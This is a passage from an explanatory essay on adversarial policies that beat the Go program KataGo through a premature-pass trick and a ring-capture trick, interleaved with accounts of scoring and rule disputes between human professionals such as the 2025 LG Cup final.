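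Wang and colleagues call this explanation credible at first sight but incorrect, because these features were off in their games. They ran most of the games with KataGo's match command, which does not support the features. For the rest, including games against people and other engines, they used a different interface and disabled the features.

This rules out a courtesy setting as the cause, but the network may still have learned something resembling human habits. Its estimates were much closer to a human count than to the official one, since it predicted a large win in positions that two people would also have scored as a large win for KataGo. Even so, a player is responsible for knowing which rules are in force, and KataGo had them in its input. Anyone who praises KataGo for following human convention would also have to explain why it stops following it as soon as it searches.

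### Whether the pass survives any search

In the abstract of the 2022 paper, as a poster on the OGS forum quoted it, the authors claimed more than they later did. Besides the result against KataGo without search, they reported a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with 64 visits, which they estimated to be about as strong as the best human players.

David Wu confirmed that KataGo's network on its own was vulnerable and that the adversary's positions tended to make it assign a higher probability to passing. But he could not reproduce the passes from the published games when he let KataGo search even slightly in the same positions.

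A commenter who relayed Wu's findings listed some possible explanations. KataGo might have changed since the version the team used, the team's own modifications might have broken something, or the part of KataGo that plays matches between programs might have had a bug. The commenter had the impression that Wu found such a bug quite plausible. The exchange did not settle which explanation was right.

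The figures published in 2023 are much closer to Wu's findings than to the original abstract. Wang and colleagues tested a pass-adversary with 200 visits that had trained only against victims without search. Its win rate fell from 100 per cent against KataGo without search to 15.3 per cent against KataGo with 8 visits. When the adversary simulated the victim's search, which takes more compute, it won 87.8 per cent of games at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16. It could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and giving the adversary more visits did not help against KataGo with 8.

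They also say Wu independently confirmed the passing weakness. This is not a contradiction if he confirmed it for the network without search, as his own report suggests.

This objection holds, and it limits the result considerably. The passing attack is good evidence about KataGo's network but almost none about KataGo as people normally run it. Critics added that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search, so nobody should expect it to play flawlessly alone. That is a fair point about how useful the attack is, but the losses are still valid, since a network that plays like a strong human without search should be able to detect that it is about to lose by more than 80 points.

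The OGS poster's objection also remains partly valid. The adversary won under the rules both programs were using but would have lost under the rules people use. Whether that win counts depends on what makes a win legitimate, and the later cases make that question easier to answer.

### Repairing the victim or changing the referee

The passing win needs both a victim that passes too early and a referee that counts dead stones as alive, so changing either one would prevent it.

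Although switching to the rulesets used on KGS seems the obvious choice to a Go player, the team did not do so because a program cannot automatically score games under them. Those rulesets rely on the players' agreement, and the adversary's training took far too many games for people to judge.

A program could make the judgement instead. KataGo already predicts who owns each point, and a referee could use these predictions to decide which stones to remove. But then the result would depend on a network that can make mistakes, and if that network were the victim's own, the victim would in effect be scoring its own games. An adversary trained against such a referee might also learn to create positions where the referee misclassifies stones as dead or alive, and those wins would be questionable too.

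One commenter proposed giving KataGo a clean-up phase under Chinese rules as well. This leaves the judgement to the players and needs no agreement, but it might not be enough on its own. In the 9 by 9 position, White would get another chance to capture the four black stones, but the board would look the same as when White first passed, so a program that made the mistake once might well make it again. The rule in the amendment to *The game of Go* that ends a game after four passes has the same limitation. KataGo would probably have to train with the clean-up phase before the phase helped.

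The referee could also remove more stones automatically than the pass-alive exception allows. But a broader rule would be hard to make both simple and correct, and it would sometimes remove stones that could have survived.

Repairing the victim avoids these problems but creates others. A few dozen visits of search stop the attack, and according to one commenter, Wu considered that a perfectly good remedy. The team's ban on early passes works even without search, but it makes games long and causes mistakes in seki. Training the network on such positions is another option, but one critic thought this would be a poor use of its capacity, because the positions do not arise in serious games and the training would make KataGo weaker elsewhere or more reluctant to pass against people.

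A poster on the OGS forum agreed that one could adjust KataGo to capture every dead stone before passing, but said that this would make it no fun to play against and less useful for analysing games.

A former OGS moderator described a case in which a bot had to be fixed anyway. A cheater had found a way to make the bot pass prematurely and used it from several accounts. The moderator contacted the bot's owner, got no answer for several days, and shut down all the related bots after another person began using the trick. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots returned a few days later. The moderator withheld the technical details, so it is unclear how closely the trick resembled the passing attack. Still, the case suggests that a stone-removal phase does not always protect a bot that passes too early.

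How the referee should score a game depends on the game's purpose. On a server for people, it should follow human practice, because both players expect that and losing over uncaptured dead stones would spoil the game. In research on the network's mistakes, switching to human practice would hide them without correcting them, because KataGo would still predict large wins in positions that are losses under the rules it is given as input.

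Researchers can also avoid much of the dispute by scoring each win both with and without the dead stones on the board. A win that remains after the dead stones are removed cannot be due to the premature pass alone. The passing wins fail this test. Wang and colleagues trained their next adversary against the repaired victim and checked that it did not win any of its games with the passing trick.

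## Scoring disputes and rule penalties between human players

Human players can also lose a won game by believing too early that it is over. In February 2002, Ryu Shikun was about to win the fifth game of the Kisei, a best-of-seven match for one of Japan's leading titles, against the defending champion, O Rissei. The match was tied at two games each. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), a news record kept by Japan's main professional association, describes what happened while the players were filling the neutral points, the empty points between the two sides' areas that count for neither player under Japanese rules.

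At move 293 Ryu said, "It's finished, isn't it?" O did not answer. O's move 298 left six of Ryu's stones with a single liberty, but Ryu played elsewhere. When Ryu noticed the danger, he seemed about to take his move back. O replied that he had never said the game was over, and he asked for the referee.

The tournament's rules left the decision to the referee, Ishida Yoshio, in consultation with the Nihon Ki-in and the sponsor, the Yomiuri newspaper. They conferred for about an hour and watched the video. Ishida then ruled that a game continues until both players agree it has ended, and the video did not show O agreeing. O captured the six stones, and Ryu resigned a game he would have won by 3.5 points. The result stood, and Ryu blamed his own carelessness.

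The ruling was less obvious than it looks. According to the Nihon Ki-in, the written rules end a game when both players pass, and an official commentary lets them fill neutral points before or after passing. Moves made after both players pass are not part of the game, so O could not have captured anything if he had agreed to stop. In practice, professionals seldom pass. One player announces that the game is over, and they fill the remaining points together. The account attributes the dispute to this habit and recommends the World Amateur Go Championship rule, under which players keep taking turns until they have filled every neutral point.

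Ryu stopped paying attention while O could still win, much as KataGo passed while its opponent could still win. But O won by capturing the stones on the board, not by having dead stones counted as alive. That probably helps explain why nobody disputed his right to play on, even though etiquette would have forbidden the capture once both players had agreed to stop.

### Disputes that came before the written rules

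Japanese professionals had disagreed about how a game ends since at least 1928. In a ranking tournament that autumn, Segoe Kensaku, playing White, and Takahashi Shigeyuki reached a thousand-year ko, a local standoff that either player can turn into a ko fight, though neither may want to take the risk. According to *2.3.5 Thousand-Year Ko*, Segoe, who was ahead, regarded the position as a kind of seki, which both sides could leave alone. Takahashi held that nobody had won until the fate of those stones was settled. They filled all the neutral points, and then Segoe passed because he saw nowhere left to play.

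The eventual ruling was that White had won but Black had not lost. A post in *The Segoe-Takahashi 10,000 year ko rules crisis* suggests that politics may have influenced this ruling more than the position did, because the game was part of a match between eastern and western Japan. The ruling did not settle whether, in later games, one player could end the game by passing while the other wanted the ko resolved.

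Twenty years later, Segoe was the referee when a similar gap in the rules appeared. In July 1948, Go Seigen played White against Iwamoto Kaoru in the first game of a ten-game match. One ko remained at the end, and the question was whether Iwamoto had to remove it by adding a stone inside his own area, which would lose him a point.

Iwamoto refused to give up a point to prevent a ko because he would win it if White started it. He had more ko threats, which are moves elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Once the opponent answers, the player who made the threat may retake in the ko, so the player with more threats can expect to win the fight.

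Go Seigen had won, and only the margin was in doubt. GoBase's *Go Seigen Best of Ten Matches* says that Segoe could not resolve the question and that the Yomiuri reported that White had won "by 1 or 2 points". No official rules existed. Several days later it emerged that a Nihon Ki-in committee had drafted provisional rules years before. *2.3.2 Connecting a Final Ko* explains that these rules excused a player with more ko threats from removing the last ko, so the margin became one point.

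In 1949 the Nihon Ki-in adopted a full set of rules that took the opposite position. They required a player to reinforce any position that would immediately become a direct ko, which would have given Go a win by two points. Iwamoto's argument is sound if the players would actually fight the ko, so the reversal didn't correct an error of logic. Under the 1949 provision, the players don't have to fight the ko and nobody has to count threats. A forum post, *1001 GoGoD Games for your Coffee Break #62 (1 Apr 2013)* (2013), describes the 1949 rules as a compromise that gave a little to each strand of opinion and didn't aim for mathematical rigour.

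They also left open whether a pass counts as a ko threat. Suppose Black has just captured in the last ko, no neutral points are left, and White, who may not retake yet, passes. If the pass counts, White can retake after Black passes too, so Black has to connect and lose a point. Otherwise, two passes end the game and Black keeps the point. *2.3.2 Connecting a Final Ko* argues for the second reading, because under the first the players could repeat the position forever. The 1989 Japanese rules nevertheless require Black to connect.

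### Why captured stones matter in Korea

The best-known recent dispute was about where a player puts captured stones. Korean and Japanese players fill the opponent's territory with them before counting, whereas Chinese players do not count them.

Captured stones also matter during play. Xinmin Evening News (2025) quotes Jin Tongshi, a veteran referee, as saying that many Korean players learn as children to estimate the score by adding the stones in the bowl lids to the territory on the board. A player who leaves a captured stone elsewhere makes her opponent's estimate less reliable and risks losing points herself. The Chinese-born professionals Jiang Zhujiu and Rui Naiwei recalled compatriots who dropped captured stones into a Japanese opponent's bowl, losing a point each time, and friendly opponents who handed the stones back.

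Disputes over the number of captured stones led to replays of two qualifying games for the Samsung Cup, an international tournament in South Korea. In 2004, Huang Yizhong and Kim Kangkeun disagreed about the count, and the referees ordered a new game after the Chinese and Korean delegations had discussed several solutions. In 2010, Lu Jia and Kim Eunsun had a similar dispute, in which one stone decided who had won by half a point.

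A replay was reasonable when nobody could establish the true count. According to Hua Xueming, a former leader of the Chinese team, Korean rules had always required players to put captured stones in the lid of the bowl, but set no penalty for breaking this rule. The Korea Baduk Association (KBA), which governs Go in South Korea, introduced a penalty on 8 November 2024.

The new Article 18, in a translation posted in the OGS thread *LG Cup Gate*, lists acts for which the referee must give a warning and a two-point penalty. These include failing to keep captured stones in the bowl lid, pressing the clock while a stone is still moving, and pressing it before removing captured stones. The referee applies the penalty by adding two of the offender's stones to the opponent's captures. A player who received a second warning lost the game.

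### The 2025 LG Cup final

The LG Cup, another international tournament in South Korea, had begun in May 2024, before the change. Ke Jie of China, who had won eight world titles, played Byun Sang-il of South Korea in the best-of-three final in January 2025. Ke won the first game by 2.5 points.

In the second game, on 22 January, Ke failed to put a captured stone in the lid at move 18. The referee penalised him two points, but only at move 44. At move 80 Ke did it again. According to Global Times' *'Rule violation' leads to loss for Chinese Go player Ke Jie*, Byun signalled to the referee, who then ruled that Ke had lost the game.

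The Chinese delegation appealed, arguing that the rule set no time for placing the stones, so Ke could still comply at any point before the end of the game. The Korean side rejected this. The translated article contains no deadline, but the delegation's reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because a stone placed in the lid just before the count doesn't help an opponent who has been estimating the score for hours. The appeal is more persuasive as a complaint about the penalty, because a player who can lose the game for breaking a rule should be able to tell when he has broken it.

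The delay before the first penalty was a separate problem because it could mislead a player in choosing a strategy, as Mai Cheng points out in a Xinmin Evening News commentary. Professionals choose between safe and risky moves partly by the expected margin, and for 26 moves neither player knew that Ke was about to lose two points, nearly the whole margin of the first game.

In the third game, the next day, the referee again gave Ke a warning and a two-point penalty, partly for the same offence. This time the argument was mainly about the clock, because the referee stopped the game while Byun was considering a difficult move that might decide whether a large group survived. Byun had 43 minutes left and Ke had 92, so time was Ke's main advantage in a game he was otherwise losing.

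According to Global Times, Ke protested, "You can't pause the game while he's still thinking." He wanted the referee to wait until Byun had moved. Mai Cheng describes a standard precaution that would have had the same effect, in which the player whose turn it is secretly gives the referee his next move before the break. The interruption lasted about two hours. The Chinese side asked for a replay but did not get one. Zhu reports in *'I'm done!' Go star Ke Jie resigns from LG Cup final* that Ke then withdrew, saying "I'm done!"

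The organisers declared Byun the champion by two games to one, although neither of his wins was decided on the board. The Chinese Weiqi Association refused to accept the result of the third game and called the timing of the intervention inappropriate. Byun said at the award ceremony that he understood Ke's position. He later said that he had not known the rule until the referee applied it to Ke, and that he thought it unnecessary.

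### Whether players accepted the result

Most of the anger was in China. The Chinese professional Lian Xiao recalled that he and other players had discussed the new rule during the Samsung Cup and agreed that no top player would report an opponent for something so trivial. Byun broke no rule by signalling to the referee, as Mai Cheng concedes, but he went against what these players thought was a shared understanding. It is unclear whether any Korean players had been part of it.

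Chinese critics also accused the referee of enforcing the article selectively. According to Mai Cheng, at move 52 of the third game Byun pressed the clock before putting a captured stone in the lid, and the referee did nothing. Article 18 forbids pressing the clock before removing captured stones. Whether it covers a stone already off the board but not yet in the lid depends on the exact sequence, which is unclear from the report.

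The claim that Ke had no warning of the rule is weaker. The KBA had notified the Chinese side, and the Chinese team had told all its players before the Samsung Cup qualifiers in November. Another Chinese player had already received the penalty in the Korean league. Global Times quotes a better objection from the former national champion Meng Tailing, who said that the rule came in after the LG Cup had started and that the organisers did not apply it until the final.

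Opinion outside China was divided. In *LG Cup 29 final fiasco*, silviu22 (2025) wanted "a big asterisk" next to Byun's win. In *LG Cup Gate*, one poster came to think the rule about captured stones was good, because the number of captured stones is open information and a player should not obscure it. Another wrote that many strong Korean professionals considered the rule necessary but now found the penalty too harsh.

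That last view seems the most defensible. One misplaced stone can throw off an opponent's estimate by a point, and a referee can fix this in seconds by asking the player to move the stone. A forfeit is out of proportion to the harm, particularly when nobody claims the player was hiding anything.

The KBA moved partway towards this position but did not change the result. China Daily (2025) reports that on 28 January the KBA apologised to fans and acknowledged that the Chinese players might not have had enough time to adjust. Its operations committee met on 3 February. Global Times' *South Korea's Go association revises disputed rules after January’s controversy* (2025), citing the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, reports that the committee abolished the automatic loss for repeated violations.

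The KBA notice translated in *LG Cup Gate* describes a more limited step. It suspends Article 18 for international events in South Korea until the association revises it, and referees at those events are to give a caution without a penalty. Domestic tournaments and league games keep the existing rules in the meantime. The two accounts are compatible if the committee dropped the forfeit and also suspended the remaining penalties for international play, as one poster in the thread understood it.

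The Chinese Weiqi Association welcomed the South Korean association's decision to change rules (Global Times, *Chinese Weiqi Association welcomes S.Korea Baduk Association's decision to change rules*, 2025). Rui and Jiang saw a wider cause in the custom of playing each international tournament under the host country's rules, because players trained under one system occasionally make mistakes under another.

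### Disagreements on a server

Much of Article 18 is unnecessary when people play on a computer, because the software counts captured stones and runs the clock. One poster in *LG Cup Gate* proposed replacing physical boards in tournaments for this reason. Others preferred wood and stones, and one recalled a mouse slip by the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo. The first poster answered that players could confirm each move before it counts. A server would also have prevented the Kisei dispute, since it records every pass.

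Software that only records the game cannot make players agree on which stones are dead. In the stone-removal phase on OGS, a losing player can refuse to mark her own dead stones or claim that living enemy stones are dead. Under area scoring, if the game can resume, her opponent can settle the dispute by playing on, without a moderator. Under territory scoring, he can lose points by playing on, so he may need someone with the authority to rule on the position as it stands.

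## The cyclic attack: capturing a group KataGo believes is safe

After repairing KataGo so that it could no longer pass too early, Wang and colleagues repeated the training and got an adversary that wins by capturing stones. This program, which they named the cyclic-adversary, lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent.

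### Training without the passing trick

The adversary again started from random weights, with the same small network and search method. Every victim now had the pass-alive defence, which removed the easy wins by passing. This is presumably why the curriculum began with a much weaker opponent than before, checkpoint 39, whose network was no larger than the adversary's.

The curriculum had 28 stages. In the first eleven, the adversary played against successive KataGo networks without search, ending with Latest. In the rest, it played against Latest with a search budget that grew from 2 visits to 131,072.

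A Go expert on the team tracked how the adversary's strategy changed by reviewing 20 games from roughly every tenth of the training. Early on, the adversary beat checkpoint 39 by capturing groups whose liberties that network had misjudged, but the expert found no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently gave up most of the board, let KataGo form a huge group with few liberties, and surrounded it with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its last two liberties to keep its stones connected. A minority of these groups were rings.

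From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked ring-shaped groups. Towards the end of training, which ran to 545 million steps, it learned to set traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture. These traps are harder for an opponent that uses search to detect.

Checkpoint 39, the weakest victim, became harder to beat as the adversary improved. The expert's explanation is that the network, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the large group. Stronger networks usually skip such moves because the moves gain nothing in ordinary games.

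### How the trap works

The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead by ordinary standards, and KataGo surrounds it, connecting its own stones into a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties.

This produces a capturing race, in which two groups have trapped each other and the side that fills the other's liberties first survives. In the invented position below, X is KataGo's ring, O is the adversary, and a dot is an empty point. The adversary's outer stones are safe and continue beyond the diagram, so KataGo cannot escape through the gaps.

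```
O O . O O O O O
O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O X O
O X O . . O X .
O X O . . O X O
. X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O
```

The ring has 20 stones and four liberties, all on the outside. The white group inside has a single eye space of two by two points, too small to divide into two eyes, so it would normally be dead. But KataGo can capture it only by playing stones into the eye, and White can capture the first three. White needs four moves to capture the ring and wins the race even if KataGo moves first, which saves the inner group.

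KataGo has many chances to prevent the capture before the outer wall closes. It can connect the ring to another of its groups or capture some of the surrounding stones. These are ordinary defensive moves, and the only difficulty is noticing that one is needed.

### A game from move 9 to move 189

Wang and colleagues describe in detail one game in which KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, analysed the game, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

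The adversary played poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and Pelrine agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage in that position. At move 20 the adversary began to build a group with the diagram's two-by-two eye space in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later because KataGo ignores moves in an area where it is already strong.

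At move 74 the adversary began using its apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the upper left. This took more than a hundred moves, during which KataGo's group looped around and connected to itself. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover the loss.

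Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In some of these, it missed the rescue because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall, usually with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway. So even a successful defence is weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger.

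### Why the scoring rules do not matter

The passing wins depended on dead stones that stayed on the board after the last pass. In the cyclic attack, the adversary captures KataGo's group by filling its last liberty, which every Go ruleset allows.

The capture is also worth the same under both ways of counting. Suppose the ring in the diagram were safe and the group inside it dead. Leaving aside the four outer liberties, Black would have 36 points under area scoring, 20 for the ring and 16 for the space inside. After the capture, White has those 36 points instead, so the margin changes by 72. Under territory scoring, Black would have had 28 points, 16 for territory and 12 for prisoners. White instead gets 44 points, 20 where the ring stood, 4 in the eye and 20 for prisoners, so the margin again changes by 72 points, about ten times komi.

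Under the rules people use, a doomed ring is lost even if the players pass before the capture, because they would remove it as dead or play on until White captured it. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which made the passing attack possible, KataGo's doomed ring would count as alive if play stopped early, so the adversary has to finish the capture.

This removes the main objection to the first attack. The remaining question is whether the result shows a weakness in KataGo or merely a stronger opponent.

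### Result and cost

The best cyclic-adversary won all 1,048 games against Latest with the pass-alive defence and no search. It also won all 1,000 games against Latest without the defence, so the attack does not depend on the weakness in seki that the defence introduced. The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo used thousands of visits.

Training the cyclic-adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, or 14.0 per cent of the estimated minimum used to train Latest. This was about 109 times the computing used for the pass-adversary, for only about eleven times as many training games, mainly because KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move in the later stages of the curriculum. The cyclic-adversary played about 1 million training games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computing was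 nearly as successful against a victim that used search.

Unlike the pass-adversary, this program trained long enough that it could in principle have become superhuman. The original KataGo needed only 513 V100 days to overtake Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The adversary's results against people rule this out. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One team member, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. In these games the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have weakened its play. The team doubts that predicting those moves more accurately would have helped the adversary much, since its attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

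The effect of board size also suggests that the ring is responsible. The adversary had trained on smaller boards too, but it beat Latest with 8,192 visits only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same boards on which it builds rings.

### Where KataGo's evaluation goes wrong

KataGo's confidence in its own victory often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured these errors with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* when the network gave probability *p* to the result that actually occurred. A player that puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent and is then defeated has a loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one that rates the game even. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the level of ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one randomly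 chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on defeat. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

These measurements show that KataGo is wrong, but not that the ring is the cause, since the adversary's games are unusual in other ways too. To isolate the ring's effect, the team compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, from a real game between an author and KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone opens the ring. The change does not affect who is winning, which groups live or die, their liberties, or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

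In the diagram above, replacing the black stone in the ring's top left corner with a white one makes the same kind of change. The other 19 black stones no longer form a closed ring, but they remain connected around the rest of it, still have four liberties and still lose the capturing race.

The team then examined the network's layers, each of which computes 256 channels, with one number per channel for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the closed and open versions of a position. Earlier layers with a sizeable overall difference had no such channels. The same channels stood out in a hand-made pair of positions and, more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe. As a control, the team changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and the effect did not appear.

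A comparison of nine versions of KataGo pointed to the same channels. The two newest versions had trained on ring positions. In layer 26, the difference between the newest version and the one named Latest closely resembled the difference between an open ring and a closed one.

Together these tests are good evidence that KataGo's network responds to the closed ring itself, but weaker evidence about where the error begins. The versions trained on rings start to diverge from the others well before layer 26, especially around layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels in layer 26 may be where the error is most visible and not its source. The team did not correct the evaluation by changing those channels, which would have tested their role more directly.

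### Wu's explanation

David Wu has suggested what the error might be, most fully in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in most of its steps each point on the board receives information only from the points next to it. Information about a distant stone has to travel from neighbour to neighbour through many layers.

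Wu thinks that the network may count liberties by passing subtotals along a group. Each stone adds its own liberties to the number arriving from one side and sends the sum on to the other side. Number the stones of a group in order, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone *i*. If $A_i^{(t)}$ is the subtotal that has reached stone *i* from the stones after it by step *t*, starting from zero, then

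$$A_i^{(t+1)} = \ell_{i+1} + A_{i+1}^{(t)}$$

A second subtotal, $B_i$, arrives from the other direction in the same way, and the stone's estimate for the whole group is $\ell_i + A_i + B_i$.

This works on an open chain because the last stone has nothing after it, so the subtotals stop growing once they have reached every stone. If the corner stone in the diagram were white, every black stone would end up with the correct total of four, provided that no two stones share a liberty. It also works when the chain branches, because there is still only one route between any two stones.

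A closed ring has no last stone, so the subtotals keep going round and count the same liberties again. The corner stone in the diagram has no liberties of its own. After 20 steps, the subtotals have gone all the way round in both directions and each includes all four liberties, so the estimate is eight. After 40 steps it is sixteen. The network would rate a group with four liberties as having plenty of time, and the error disappears as soon as one stone opens the ring. A real network would not follow this arithmetic exactly, but a similar process would explain both the overconfidence and the effect of a single stone.

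A programmer could prevent the double counting by keeping a list of the stones already visited. Wu argues that this takes more memory and a more complex method, which training does little to reinforce. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, and that a notable case comes up in professional play only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

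One commenter doubted that this was a complete explanation, because KataGo solves other problems in which the liberties are inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his view. He had edited many of the misjudged positions so that the inner group was still surrounded but the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves, and KataGo then evaluated them correctly. Whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring made no difference.

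Wu's edits and the paired positions establish that a closed ring triggers the error. The idea that the network double-counts liberties is a conjecture. Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening, but had no explicit evidence. Nobody had found the mechanism in the network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, lists looking for it as a possible project.

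The simplest version of the idea also has a problem. The network's input marks stones with three liberties or fewer, so the network no longer needs to count once the ring is down to three, yet it often remains confident until a move before the capture. Perhaps an inflated estimate from elsewhere in the network outweighs the input, or perhaps the network misjudges both how many liberties the ring has and whether it has eyes.

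In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu was more cautious and said that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake. He discussed the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The owner of a false eye will eventually have to fill it to keep the group connected. The rule fails for some looped groups, whose stones stay connected around the loop. One such shape, which players call the two-headed dragon, can live with two eyes that look false.

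This rule works for ordinary groups and fails for rings, but by itself it would make KataGo judge a living ring to be dead. The attack depends on the opposite error, in which KataGo judges a dying ring to be safe. Double counting better explains an error in that direction.

Later work has weakened one part of Wu's original account. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program on a transformer, a network that does not depend on passing information between neighbouring points, and found that cyclic attacks beat it too. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause. The rarity of rings in self-play could still be a cause, since a different network trained on similar games may also learn a shortcut that fails on rings. Wu had said at the time that he did not know whether a transformer would do any better.

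### The attack on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, or 6.1 per cent, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, or 3.5 per cent. Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against Latest with 128 visits, which the team considers superhuman.

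These rates are low, and one commenter on the LessWrong post at first took them to mean that only KataGo had the problem. An author of the paper replied that a person who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players, whereas this adversary loses to a weak amateur. Its wins also came from capturing rings. The commenter withdrew the objection.

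Thirteen wins in 274 games show that the weakness exists in both programs, but not how serious it is. The adversary had never played either program, and its search predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so it often prepared for replies they did not make. Wu expects an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to beat that program consistently. This is plausible, but the transfer games do not test it.

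Wu also gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same kind, and all three misjudged them badly. This is more direct evidence of a shared error because it does not depend on whether the adversary can steer an unfamiliar opponent into building a ring. Pelrine later beat Leela Zero with the same attack, doing the steering by hand.

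## How much search the victim must be allowed

The same KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search, but far better than any person when given a few thousand visits per move. The passing attack, which gets KataGo to end the game too early, stops working at a few dozen visits, but the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of KataGo's stones, still wins most games at ten million. Whether an adversary has beaten a superhuman program therefore depends on how much search the program had and how well anyone can judge its strength at that setting.

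### Strength at each number of visits

A program is superhuman if it would beat the best human players in most games. Wang and colleagues arrived at their rating of 2,738 for Latest without search through a chain of other programs, linked by differences in Elo rating. A player who leads by *d* points should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the games. The calculation has five steps:

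1. ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits won all 20 of its games against four professionals, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The team assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time and put it 400 points above the top human rating of 3,845, at 4,245.
2. ELF OpenGo played those games with a prototype network. The final network is about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
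3. The strongest network in Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo was slightly better than ELF OpenGo's final network when both used 1,600 visits. The team assumed that the two would also be about equal at 80,000 visits.
4. Cutting that older KataGo network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, by extrapolation from its results at smaller budgets. This leaves 3,561.
5. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older network with 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points lower, at 2,738.

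The team then measured how much Latest gains from search. In the table below, the rows for 64 and 128 visits are interpolated between the team's figures for 8 and 512, assuming each doubling of visits adds the same number of points.

| Visits per move | Gain over no search | Estimated rating | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 325 | 3,063 | top 500 in the world |
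| 64 | about 1,040 | about 3,780 | close to the best player |
| 128 | about 1,280 | about 4,020 | somewhat above the best player |
| 512 | 1,762 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best player |

These ratings are rough. A program that wins 20 games out of 20 could plausibly have a true win rate of 83 per cent, which would give it a lead of 277 points instead of 400, and only over those four opponents. The fourth step assumes that each doubling of the visits adds about 148 points, while Latest gains about 240 per doubling between 8 and 512 visits. Extra search may well add less at higher budgets, but an error in this step would shift every rating in the table. An earlier version of the paper left out the second step and put Latest without search at 2,588, and correcting that omission shifted all the ratings.

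KataGo's gains from search were also measured in games among KataGo networks, and an advantage over a closely related program may shrink against a person.

The KGS rankings do not depend on this chain, but they may understate a bot's strength in a first game. People on the server can play the same bot many times and learn its habits, while the bot never adapts to them, so some of its opponents may already have been exploiting it a little.

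Errors of this size matter mainly near the threshold for superhuman play. If every rating in the table were 200 points too high, KataGo with 128 visits would be slightly weaker than the best human, but with 512 visits it would still be about 450 points ahead. The team calls Latest superhuman from 128 visits upwards, which is a reasonable guess at 128 visits and a safe claim at 4,096, the setting in its main results.

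### How the claim changed between versions

The first version of the paper, in November 2022, was about the passing attack. The abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* for one workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gave a win rate above 80 per cent when KataGo had enough search to be "near-superhuman". The paper's abstract for another NeurIPS workshop used the same phrase but gave a figure above 50 per cent. Neither abstract gave the number of visits.

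A poster on the Online Go Server forum quoted an abstract saying that the adversary won 80 per cent of games when KataGo used 64 visits. Another version gives 80 per cent at 32 visits and at most 54 per cent at 64. The difference between the two claims is larger than it looks, because KataGo plays like a strong professional at 32 visits and close to the level of the best player in the world at 64.

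The 54 per cent win rate also required the adversary to use 4,096 visits, 64 times as many as the victim. A second variant, which used only 200 visits but simulated KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns, won 49 per cent of its games. Its win rate fell below 10 per cent when KataGo had 128 visits.

None of these search figures appear in the final version. The passing attack now fails at 32 visits, where the simulating variant had earlier won more than 99 per cent of its games. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. The lower figures, which agree with David Wu's own tests, are the ones to use.

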